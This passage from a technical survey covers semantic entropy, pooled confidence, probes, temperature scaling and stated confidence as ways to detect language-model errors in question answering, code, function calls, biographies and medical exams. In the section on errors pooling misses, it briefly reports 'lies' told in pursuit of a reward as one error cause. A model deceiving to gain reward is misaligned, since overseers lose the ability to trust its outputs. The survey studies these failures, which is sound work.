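Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe two explanations from earlier work. The reward models used in some kinds of preference training tend to give higher scores to responses that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Preference training can also concentrate probability on the preferred answer and reduce the probability of other answers that might be right. In either case, repeated samples from the model would agree more than its accuracy justifies.

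### How written reasoning changes confidence

The mechanism in the theory should fail when a model writes out its reasoning, because the model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through the steps. The base models were well calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself didn't cause the poor calibration.

The base models' underconfidence comes from comparing the share of one answer with the accuracy of a vote. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 reach different wrong answers. The semantic confidence is 0.6. But if the right answer is the most common one on almost every such problem, the vote's accuracy is close to 100%. A system that treated 0.6 as its chance of being right would refuse many questions it could answer correctly.

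Calibration was reliable under conditions that are now unusual, because most people use instruction-trained models and many of these write out reasoning. A semantic confidence of 0.8 from such a model might correspond to an accuracy well above or below 80%. Anyone who wants to treat the score as a probability should first compare it with the model's accuracy on questions with known answers, using the same style of answer.

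Whether pooled confidence matches accuracy is also less clear for longer answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that earlier tests used short answers to single-step questions. It compares base, instruction-trained and reasoning models from five providers on long scientific answers, and its title states a conclusion in favour of semantic calibration.

### Whether a model can predict its own answers

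The conjecture depends on whether a model can predict its answers from the question alone, and Nakkiran and colleagues tested this directly. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each GSM8K question, they took the base model's 50 sampled answers, reduced them to standard form, and trained the adapter to produce those final answers immediately, even when the base model had written out its reasoning first.

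The adapter's target is whatever the base model would answer, right or wrong. The test therefore needs no correct answers. Its result is the gap between the adapter's log loss and the lowest loss possible, which is the base model's semantic entropy:

$$\text{gap} = \text{log loss of the adapter} - H(C)$$

In the pages example, the semantic entropy is 0.64 nats. An adapter that predicted 0.5 for each answer would have a loss of 0.69 nats and a gap of 0.05. An adapter that predicted the model's probabilities, 0.66 and 0.34, would have no gap.

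The test covered all three answer styles on five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The base model was well calibrated where the gap was small. The large gaps and calibration errors occurred with written reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

The test gives 15 points, all from one family of models and one dataset. Five involve written reasoning, which could affect calibration for some other reason. The smallest model's sentences are therefore especially useful, because that model was poorly calibrated without written reasoning and the adapter test identified it. More cases like this would make the explanation much more convincing.

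### Reading uncertainty from hidden states

Another way to find out what a model can predict about its own answers is to look at its hidden states. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts something from them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* describes a probe for semantic entropy, which the researchers trained in four steps:

1. Generate one answer to each question and save a hidden state.
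2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculate the count-only semantic entropy.
3. Label each question "high" or "low", with the cut-off that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state.

Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, which avoids most of the computation that sampling requires. It can also use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

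The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes that used only the question did slightly worse. This supports the idea that models have information about the spread of their answers before they start writing. But sorting questions into high and low entropy is much easier than predicting the probability of each answer, which the adapter had to do.

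Some of the highest values may also come from probes just recognising yes-or-no questions. BioASQ contains many of these, and they tend to have low semantic entropy because they have few possible answers.

To check that the probes respond to uncertainty, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. The questions themselves stayed the same, so it is unlikely that the probe relied only on their topic or form.

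### Whether probes transfer to new data

The researchers also used the semantic entropy probes to predict wrong answers and compared them with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. On questions from the same datasets as the training questions, both kinds did about equally well. On a dataset left out of training, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They still did worse than semantic entropy calculated from ten samples.

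The paper suggests that semantic entropy is easier to predict than correctness because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. A probe trained on correctness might learn which topics the model does badly on in one dataset, and that would be little help on another dataset.

Later work on correctness probes is more encouraging about transfer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on models' hidden states before they answered general trivia questions. The models came from three families and had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted correctness on other, varied datasets of factual questions, and did so better than the confidence the models stated in advance. Probe scores were usually low when a model replied "I don't know".

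*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that uncertainty probes do well on data like their training data but mostly fail on other data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers became harder to separate as the new data grew less like the training data. For long answers, probes looked much more robust when a language model marked the answers in both training and testing.

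These findings are compatible if probes transfer between similar kinds of question but not to different tasks. A probe trained on trivia might be useful for geography questions, but its scores for summaries or legal analysis would need a separate check. In any case, a semantic entropy probe outputs the probability that the entropy is high, so its output would need calibration before anyone could treat it as a probability of error.

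### Adjusting the temperature

The simplest way to correct a model's confidence is temperature scaling, which finds the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers and uses it for every new question. For an ordinary classifier, a higher temperature makes the most probable class less probable, which corrects overconfidence.

Temperature can affect pooled confidence differently. In the pages example, suppose the first token decides which of the four strings the model writes. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the pooled confidence in 15 from 0.66 to 0.70. Lowering it to 0.25 reduces that confidence to 0.45 and makes 20 the most probable answer, because a low temperature favours the single most probable string, here "20 pages", over an answer with several wordings. Choosing a temperature to improve token probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee better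 pooled confidence.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* compares a fitted temperature with the two fixed values used in earlier work, 1 and 0.5. The experiments used three instruction-trained models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters and three datasets, with ten samples per question. The fitted temperature generally improved both calibration and AUROC. On SQuAD, where the models received a passage with each question, calibration was already good, so most of the improvement was in AUROC.

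These are the AUROC values of count-only semantic entropy for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

The choice of temperature changed AUROC by 0.08 to 0.21, much more than pooling improved it in most of the comparisons described earlier. Temperature can have this large an effect because it changes which answers the model produces, as well as the size of the scores.

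The results also depended on which answer the researchers marked. The values in the table are for an answer from the largest meaning class. When the researchers instead marked a separate, greedily decoded answer, the values for the fitted temperature were 0.849, 0.758 and 0.707. But their marking rule for the largest class was lenient. They checked up to four answers from the class and accepted the class if any of them matched the reference. If the judge had wrongly merged a correct answer with incorrect ones, the whole class could still count as correct, which would raise the measured accuracy and make the model look less overconfident.

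More complicated corrections did worse. One used a small extra network to choose a different temperature for each token, and another gave every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset. The paper argues that such methods use much of their flexibility on filler words, which have little to do with the answer. A single temperature can't adapt to individual words.

In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the number of samples affected calibration more than ranking. Going from 5 to 25 samples barely changed the AUROC, while the calibration error fell until about ten samples and then levelled off. One would expect this if small samples overstate the share of the largest class on most questions.

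Temperature scaling requires control over the temperature, which the commercial models described earlier don't allow. Their users can still correct the final score. If answers with 80% agreement are right 65% of the time on test questions, a system can report 0.65 instead. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged as long as higher agreement still maps to higher confidence, and users would need to redo it for a new model or kind of question.

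People who can train the model can also try to improve its calibration through training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes sampling several answers to each question and giving two rewards, one for correct answers and one for making agreement among the samples a better sign of correctness. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also uses training, and tests four open models that its researchers chose because they were notably badly calibrated after preference training.

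### Confidence stated in words

Stated confidence, such as "90%" or "high", avoids the problem of paraphrase because it applies to the claim however the model words it. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) compare this to a person who says a vaccine is likely to be effective, meaning to express confidence about the vaccine, not about the word "vaccine". They note that one can sometimes add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases, but that a complex claim has too many.

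Stated confidence also works when a question has several correct answers. Suppose someone asks a model to name any prime number below 208, and it answers 7, 13 and 101 equally often. Its semantic confidence in each answer is only 1/3, although all three are right. The model could correctly state 100% confidence.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, now obsolete, to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. They divided the problems into types and used GPT-3's accuracy on each type as the target confidence. This target is rough because it is too low for easy problems of a hard type, such as 10 × 10. They trained the model only on addition and subtraction, then tested it on questions with several correct answers and on harder problems with multiplication and division.

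The table gives the Brier score and, in brackets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins with equal numbers of answers. Lower is better for both. P(True) here comes from a version of GPT-3 trained on right and wrong answers, and the prompt contains no other sampled answers.

| Confidence measure | Several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated percentage | 0.220 (0.164) | 0.155 (0.190) |
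| Normalised probability of the answer | 0.374 (0.337) | 0.104 (0.094) |
| P(True) | 0.337 (0.384) | 0.117 (0.071) |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 (0.311) | 0.153 (0.085) |

Stated confidence was clearly best for questions with several correct answers, where the probability of one answer is a poor measure for the same reason as in the prime number example. On multiplication and division, where each problem has only one correct answer, stated confidence was no better than giving every answer the same confidence, and its calibration was the worst of the four. Lin and colleagues say the method generalises reasonably well to both tests, but the multiplication and division result doesn't really support that.

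Recent models can state a confidence without special training, but the number may not be reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three ways of asking for confidence on MMLU and compared base models with instruction-trained ones in the chat format. Averaging their results over the six models gives these calibration errors:

| Method | Base models | Instruction-trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
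| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

These errors look larger than they would in ordinary use. The researchers presented each question's four options in turn as the model's answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. A model that stated 90% every time would have an error of 0.65, close to the 0.61 in the table. The result therefore shows that the models did not lower their stated confidence enough for wrong answers, but not how well calibrated they are on answers they would choose themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that in instruction-trained models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities.

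Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message, then asked the model for its confidence. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.27 for the verbal scale. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the average calibration error by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, respectively, and needs no training or extra samples. But the answer's chance of being right is the same in both cases, so a score that changes this much can't be a direct measure of what the model has learned about the question.

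## Pooling in mathematics, code, function calls, long passages and medicine

Most of the evidence so far comes from short answers to factual questions. Other tasks need their own rule for when two outputs are equivalent, and their own way of checking it.

| Task | Two outputs are the same if | Usual check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | their final answers have the same value | rewrite the answers in a standard form and compare |
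| Code | the programs give the same output for every input | run both on test inputs |
| Function calls | they call the same functions with the same arguments | parse both calls and compare the parts |
| Long passages | (the rule applies to single claims, not whole passages) | turn each claim into questions and compare new answers |
| Medicine | they mean the same to a clinician | ask a language model whether each answer implies the other |

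### Voting on the final answer

For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer from each solution and converts it to a standard form, so that "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" all become 0.5. Text rules alone can't match some equivalent answers, such as √8 and 2√2, so the program needs algebra software to simplify them.

Rounding is harder because matching numbers within a tolerance is not transitive. If the program accepts two numbers as equal when they differ by less than 0.005, it matches 1/3 with 0.33, and 0.33 with 0.326, but not 1/3 with 0.326. The groups can therefore depend on the order of the samples, as they did with "about 15 pages".

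Self-consistency, the vote mentioned earlier, uses this kind of pooling to choose an answer. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampling many chains of reasoning for each problem. The vote estimates

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r, a \mid x)$$

where $a$ is a final answer and $r$ runs over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it. This is the same sum as for paraphrases, with a meaning class that contains every text ending in that answer.

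Suppose ten chains end in "2/3" four times, "1/2" three times, "0.5" twice and "3/4" once. If the program compares the answers as text, 2/3 wins with four votes. If it first converts them to a standard form, 0.5 counts as 1/2, which then wins with five votes.

Wang and colleagues reported that voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 17.9 percentage points. The models they used are long obsolete, and current ones make so few mistakes on GSM8K that voting can add little.

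A vote improves accuracy only on problems where the right answer is the most common one. If a problem has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, a vote of 11 samples is right 75% of the time and a vote of 101 is right 98% of the time. With a probability of 0.4, the same votes are right 25% and 2% of the time. When the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win without a majority, for example with a probability of 0.4 against six wrong answers with 0.1 each.

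### Agreement as a training reward

A vote can also replace the answer key in training. Zuo and colleagues did this in 2025 with a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers a problem many times, and a program gives a reward of 1 to every sample that ends in the most common final answer and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the rewarded samples more probable.

With enough samples, a model's average reward on a problem is the probability of its most common answer:

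$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \approx \max_c\, p(c \mid x)$$

This is the semantic confidence, so the training directly raises the score that other methods use to detect errors. Suppose a model answers 1/2 in 50% of samples, 2/3 in 40% and 3/4 in 10%. Training increases the share of 1/2, which makes single samples more accurate if 1/2 is correct and makes the model repeat the same mistake more often if it isn't.

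Enough of this training would bring the semantic entropy close to zero on every problem, and agreement would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who trains a model this way should recheck any confidence threshold afterwards.

Two methods described earlier reduce the risk. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* skips high-entropy problems, where the vote is least reliable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* doesn't encourage agreement for its own sake, but it needs an answer key.

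### Programs that do the same thing

Two programs can do the same job with completely different code, or give different results despite differing by only one character. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output, so in practice a system runs the sampled programs on a set of test inputs and groups those whose outputs all match. This doesn't require the correct outputs, so it works even when nobody has written a full test.

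DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming competitions, ran its candidate programs on extra inputs generated by another model, grouped the programs by their outputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups.

When programs are grouped by their outputs, the entropy depends on the test inputs. Suppose a model writes ten programs to find the median of a list. When the list has an even length, six correctly average the two middle numbers and four return the larger of the two. On the list 3, 1, 2, all ten return 2, so they form one group and the entropy is zero. On the list 1, 2, 3, 4, six return 2.5 and four return 3, so the entropy is 0.67 nats.

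Random tests can miss a rare difference between programs. If two programs disagree on 1% of possible inputs, 20 random tests will miss the difference 82% of the time, and 100 will miss it 37% of the time. Running too few tests therefore makes a model look more certain than it is.

Matching outputs may also be too loose a standard. Two sorting programs can return the same list even though one takes a second and the other an hour. If speed matters to the user, the system should also compare running times, just as it should compare exact wording when the answer is a line of Shakespeare.

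### Function calls

A function call is structured text that a model writes to trigger an action in other software, such as a bank transfer or a database query. Some of these actions cannot be undone, so a system needs a confidence score before it carries out the call.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) compared such scores on eight open models with 0.5 billion to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test. In one example, the model is given a description of a function that calculates a triangle's area and is asked for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. A correct call is `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5)`. Putting the height first or adding a space changes the string but not the call.

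The researchers sampled ten calls per request at temperature 1 and grouped them in two ways. Exact matching groups two calls together only if their text is identical. The other method parses each call into a syntax tree, which records the function and pairs each argument's name with its value, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter.

They also tried the entailment test on one model, Qwen2.5 7B, where its AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.75 for exact matching. Entailment holds between statements that can be true or false, and a function call is an instruction.

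Exact matching does no pooling of different wordings, so comparing it with the syntax tree gives the clean test of pooling that most question-answering studies lack. These are the mean AUROC values over the eight models:

| Score | Calls generated | Solvable requests | With unsolvable requests added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length-normalised string entropy | 10 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy, exact matching | 10 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
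| Semantic entropy, syntax tree | 10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Probability of the greedy call | 1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

An unsolvable request is one that the available function can't fulfil, so any call is a mistake.

Pooling with the syntax tree raised the AUROC by about 0.02 on solvable requests but made no difference when unsolvable ones were included. In a model-by-model comparison, the median difference favoured the syntax tree on nine of ten overlapping sets of requests, but it was statistically significant on only one. With eight models, the test could detect only very consistent differences. The probability of a single greedy call still did better on average, as it had in Aichberger and colleagues' question-answering tests.

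Pooling looks more useful for deciding which calls to refuse. Ye and colleagues calculated how much of the best possible error reduction each score achieved as a system refused up to 30% of requests. On solvable requests, semantic entropy achieved 43% with the syntax tree and 38% with exact matching, while the probability of the greedy call achieved 40%.

Raising the temperature to 1.5 also increased the AUROC of the syntax-tree version by 0.04 on solvable requests, and taking 30 samples at temperature 1 increased it by 0.03. With either change, the syntax-tree version matched or slightly exceeded the AUROC of the greedy call's probability on these requests, but it still did worse when the test included unsolvable ones.

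A vote, which measures the share of samples in the largest group, predicted errors as well as or slightly worse than count-only semantic entropy on every set of requests. Either measure would work for a commercial model that doesn't provide token probabilities.

### Why a rigid format leaves little to pool

When a model writes a function call, the prompt contains the names of the functions and arguments, and the format fixes most of the punctuation. The model can vary little besides the order of the arguments, the spacing and the style of quotation marks. Ye and colleagues found an average token probability of 0.97 for function calls, compared with 0.71 for answers to Natural Questions. If every token had the average probability, a 20-token function call would have a probability of 0.54, and a 20-token answer would have a probability of 0.001.

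Sampled function calls also differ less in meaning. Ten samples formed 3.4 groups on average for function calls and 6.4 for Natural Questions. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B wrongly added the argument `year=1882` to the last of several calls. All the sampled calls repeated the mistake and differed only in trivial syntax. Pooling them correctly gives an entropy of zero, which makes the wrong call look safe. The greedy call's probability still gives a small warning, because the model assigned the token "year" a probability slightly below 1.

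A rigid format also allows a way to ignore wording that takes less computation, because it needs only one generated call and no grouping. The grammar of a call identifies the tokens that carry meaning, such as function names, argument values and the punctuation that marks whether another argument follows. A program can multiply the probabilities of just those tokens. This raised the mean AUROC on solvable requests from 0.76 to 0.78, although the comparison by model found no reliable advantage. Calibration improved more clearly, with the error falling from 0.147 to 0.091.

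Even comparing syntax trees misses some equivalent calls. One function in the test set has an optional argument, `get_area`, that defaults to `True`. A call with `get_area=True` does the same thing as a call without it, but a comparison of names and values would treat them as different. To match them, the judge would need to fill in the defaults first.

### Claims in a long passage

A biography contains many claims, and two versions can agree on some and conflict on others. Grouping whole passages by meaning would therefore put nearly every sample in its own class.

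Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues found that if a model rewrites the next sentence of a biography several times, one version may be about the person's family and another about their profession. The sentences differ in meaning, so the semantic entropy is high, but they don't contradict each other. The model is uncertain about which fact to mention next, which is weak evidence of whether the facts are right.

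To avoid this, the researchers fixed the topic by turning each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer. The prompt tells it not to put the claim's own facts in the questions, since that could give the answer away.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible. It sees the text that came before the claim, but not the claim itself.
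4. A program groups the three new answers and the original claim by meaning, using the looser entailment rule described earlier, and calculates the entropy from the counts.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

With only four items to group, each question has one of five possible scores:

| Sizes of the groups | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.56 |
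| 2 and 2 | 0.69 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 1.04 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.39 |

Including the original claim matters when the new answers agree with one another but not with it. Suppose a biography states that someone studied chemistry, and all three new answers are "biology". The new answers alone have an entropy of zero, but adding the claim raises it to 0.56. The entropy is also 0.56 if two new answers are "chemistry" and the third is "biology", because entropy doesn't depend on which item disagrees with the rest. The share of the four items that match the claim, counting the claim itself, distinguishes the two cases, since it is a quarter in the first and three quarters in the second.

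The average can also hide an error in one part of a claim. If a claim gives the right subject but the wrong university, and only two of the six questions are about the university, even complete disagreement on those two gives an average of just 0.46.

The test used biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers checked all 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found 45 false. The entropy score had a higher AUROC than two alternatives. In one, GPT-4 was asked whether the claim was likely to be true. The other was a version of P(True) in which GPT-4 was shown the new answers and asked ten times whether the claim was true, and the score was the share of "yes" replies.

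Rejecting claims by entropy also left the most accurate remaining claims until about 20% had been rejected, after which P(True) was slightly better. This is good evidence that the procedure finds false claims, although 45 errors from one model is a small test. The test doesn't measure how much pooling contributed, because the researchers didn't have GPT-4's token probabilities and so couldn't compute string entropy for comparison.

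Most of the procedure's errors came from questions that missed the point of the claim. Writing six questions instead of three improved coverage but required more computation. Each claim needs 18 new answers, so a biography with seven claims needs 126, plus the calls that extract the claims and write the questions.

GPT-4 also often declined to answer. If more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", the program assigned the maximum uncertainty. Without this rule, several refusals could have formed one large group and made the model look certain.

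### Questions from a medical exam

*Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private collection, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers rewrote the multiple-choice questions to ask for short free-text answers. The journal version, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, reports that 1,670 of 1,824 questions remained after exclusions.

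GPT-4o answered each question ten times at temperature 1, and a two-way entailment test grouped the answers. The comparison score was perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. This score adjusts for length but does not pool probability across paraphrases.

The AUROC was 0.76 for semantic entropy, 0.75 for the count-only version and 0.62 for perplexity. Accuracy was about 50% whichever way the answer was chosen. Semantic entropy did better than perplexity in both parts of the exam, with 0.77 against 0.66 in Part One, which mostly tests knowledge, and 0.73 against 0.59 in Part Two, which mostly tests clinical reasoning. At temperature 0.2, the AUROC fell to 0.71 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for perplexity.

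The gap of 0.14 probably overstates the benefit of pooling. Semantic entropy uses ten answers and perplexity only one, so the comparison also includes the benefit of sampling. The two scores were also tested on different answers: the researchers graded the answer with the lowest perplexity for perplexity, and an answer from the largest group for semantic entropy. If two groups tied for largest, they counted the question as wrong. Ties are common when the answers are scattered, so this rule automatically counts some high-entropy questions as wrong, which raises the AUROC of semantic entropy.

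Three specialists then checked 105 randomly chosen questions. With their marks, the AUROC was 0.97 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for perplexity. The table shows how often they accepted the answer:

| Number of groups | Largest group accepted | Lowest-perplexity answer accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 57% |
| 2 | 11% | 37% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 13% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% |

The first row is hard to explain. If all ten answers are in one group, that group includes the lowest-perplexity answer, which should nearly always get the same mark as the group. When GPT-4o marked the answers, both figures were 86%. The specialists may have applied different standards to single answers and groups, so the AUROC of 0.97 deserves much less weight than the result from the full set.

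The specialists also found that the grouping was completely right for only 30% of questions. One mistake among the ten answers was enough for a question to fail, so the judge's accuracy on individual comparisons may have been much higher. If grouping took nine comparisons with independent errors, a judge would reach 30% with an accuracy of 87% per comparison. If it took 45, the judge would need 97%. Kuhn and colleagues measured an accuracy between these figures for their judge.

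Semantic entropy could still rank questions fairly well, because a few misplaced answers often change the score only slightly. But Penny-Dimri and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat the groups themselves as a reliable list of the possible answers. A doctor who saw three groups might be looking at one diagnosis worded three ways.

### Questions about medical images

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested whether refusing questions the models were uncertain about would make GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more accurate on radiology images. They used 206 clinical cases that asked for a diagnosis and 500 questions from a public test, divided equally among scan type, imaging plane, organ and abnormality.

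Each model answered every question 15 times at temperature 1 and then judged which of its answers were equivalent. A medical student marked a separate low-temperature answer and referred uncertain cases to two radiologists.

The stricter of two cut-offs rejected questions with an entropy above 0.3. The study used base-10 logarithms, so the cut-off equals 0.69 nats, about the entropy of an even split between two answers. A question could pass even if the model gave one answer nine times and a conflicting answer six times.

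GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all 706 questions to 76.3% on the 334 that passed. GPT-4.1's rose from 54.8% to 68.3% on 499 questions, going by the results for the separate datasets (the paper's summary gives 63.8%, which doesn't fit them). The gains varied greatly by type of question:

| Question | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, kept | GPT-4.1, all | GPT-4.1, kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of scan | 81.6% | 84.2% (114 of 125) | 83.2% | 85.2% (115 of 125) |
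| Imaging plane | 71.2% | 79.0% (105 of 125) | 76.0% | 77.8% (117 of 125) |
| Organ | 69.6% | 77.3% (75 of 125) | 80.8% | 83.6% (110 of 125) |
| Abnormality | 13.6% | 36.4% (11 of 125) | 12.8% | 9.7% (31 of 125) |
| Diagnosis of a clinical case | 34.0% | 48.3% (29 of 206) | 34.5% | 45.2% (126 of 206) |

Much of the overall gain came from removing the hardest kinds of question. If GPT-4o's accuracy within each kind had stayed the same, the change in the mix of questions would have raised its overall accuracy from 51.7% to about 69%. The remaining 7 points came from picking out the better answers within each kind. A rule that refused every question about abnormalities and diagnoses would have achieved much of this improvement without any sampling.

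The filter was least useful on questions about abnormalities, where a doctor would need it most. GPT-4.1 answered 31 of these questions consistently enough to pass the filter, but got 28 of them wrong. The study tested the filtering system as a whole, with no unpooled score for comparison, so it can't show how much grouping answers by meaning contributed.

The researchers estimated the cost at $0.72 per question, including $0.61 for the judge. They checked every pair of answers in both directions, which takes 210 calls for 15 answers, instead of comparing each answer only with the first member of each group. Run in parallel, the whole process took about six seconds.

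One medical study used exam questions and the other used existing images, with the most informative slice of each scan already selected by a person. Neither took place in routine care. Wienholt and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and recommend trials in clinical practice, partly because nobody knows whether frequent refusals would make such a system impractical or doctors would trust the remaining answers too much.

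Good test results may not carry over to patient care. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The model was 90% accurate on its own, but the physicians who used it were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't.

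## Errors that pooling does not reveal

In the earlier sotorasib example, the model sometimes named the drug's correct target, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues call the wrong answer a confabulation because it is arbitrary, depending on something irrelevant such as the random seed. A consistent error, by contrast, is a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time.

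Suppose ten samples all have different wordings. The table shows the entropies, in nats, for three possible sets of answers:

| Ten sampled answers | String entropy | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten wordings of G12C (right) | 2.30 | 0 |
| Six wordings of G12C and four of G12D | 2.30 | 0.67 |
| Ten wordings of G12D (wrong) | 2.30 | 0 |

In the last row, one meaning class contains all ten samples, so the semantic entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$ and the semantic confidence is 1. Ten wordings of the right answer get the same scores, and string entropy can't distinguish the two cases either.

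Farquhar and colleagues list three causes of errors that their method was not designed to catch: training on false information such as common misconceptions, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

"Confabulation" also has a nearly opposite meaning in newer work. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for an error that persists however the question is reworded. Some errors fit both definitions, as when a model names a different wrong protein every time.

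### How often models are confidently wrong

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly both with greedy decoding and in five random samples, then asked these questions again after a distracting introduction. One introduction came from a child who wanted help with a school project, and the other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test. The researchers counted how many of the new wrong answers exceeded a certainty threshold. They chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

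Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion parameters) were above the certainty threshold. The certainty measures included semantic entropy. Instruction training made the problem worse. In one test, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-trained version, about 20% began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.9.

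Confident errors also tended to occur on the same questions under both introductions. Simhi and colleagues measured this overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets of confident errors divided by the number in at least one. When they used semantic entropy to measure confidence, the similarity was between 7% and 27%, compared with 3% to 11% for randomly chosen errors.

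These are unusual errors, though, because the model answers the plain question correctly. Simhi and colleagues excluded cases where a model always gives the same wrong answer and is certain of it. Pooling answers over several versions of the prompt might reveal the errors they did study, since the answer changes with the introduction. The Alice and Bob prompt also describes Bob, who has to answer, as the weaker student, so some of his mistakes could be role-play.

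*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. For each question, the study generated one greedy answer and 15 random samples at temperature 0.5, and called an error consistent if an entailment test found all 16 answers equivalent. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

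They also tested how well different scores separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the mean AUROC values over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets:

| Score | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
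| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy follows partly from its definition. A consistent error has an entropy of zero, or close to it in a fresh sample, and no correct answer can score below zero. If 90% of the correct answers also have zero entropy, they tie with the consistent errors and the AUROC is 0.45. The other scores also do worse, which is more informative because they don't measure agreement between samples.

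The method in the last row uses the hidden states of a second model as it reads the first model's answer. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The second model doesn't need to generate anything, so the check takes much less computation than sampling more answers, but it requires labelled training data and access to hidden states.

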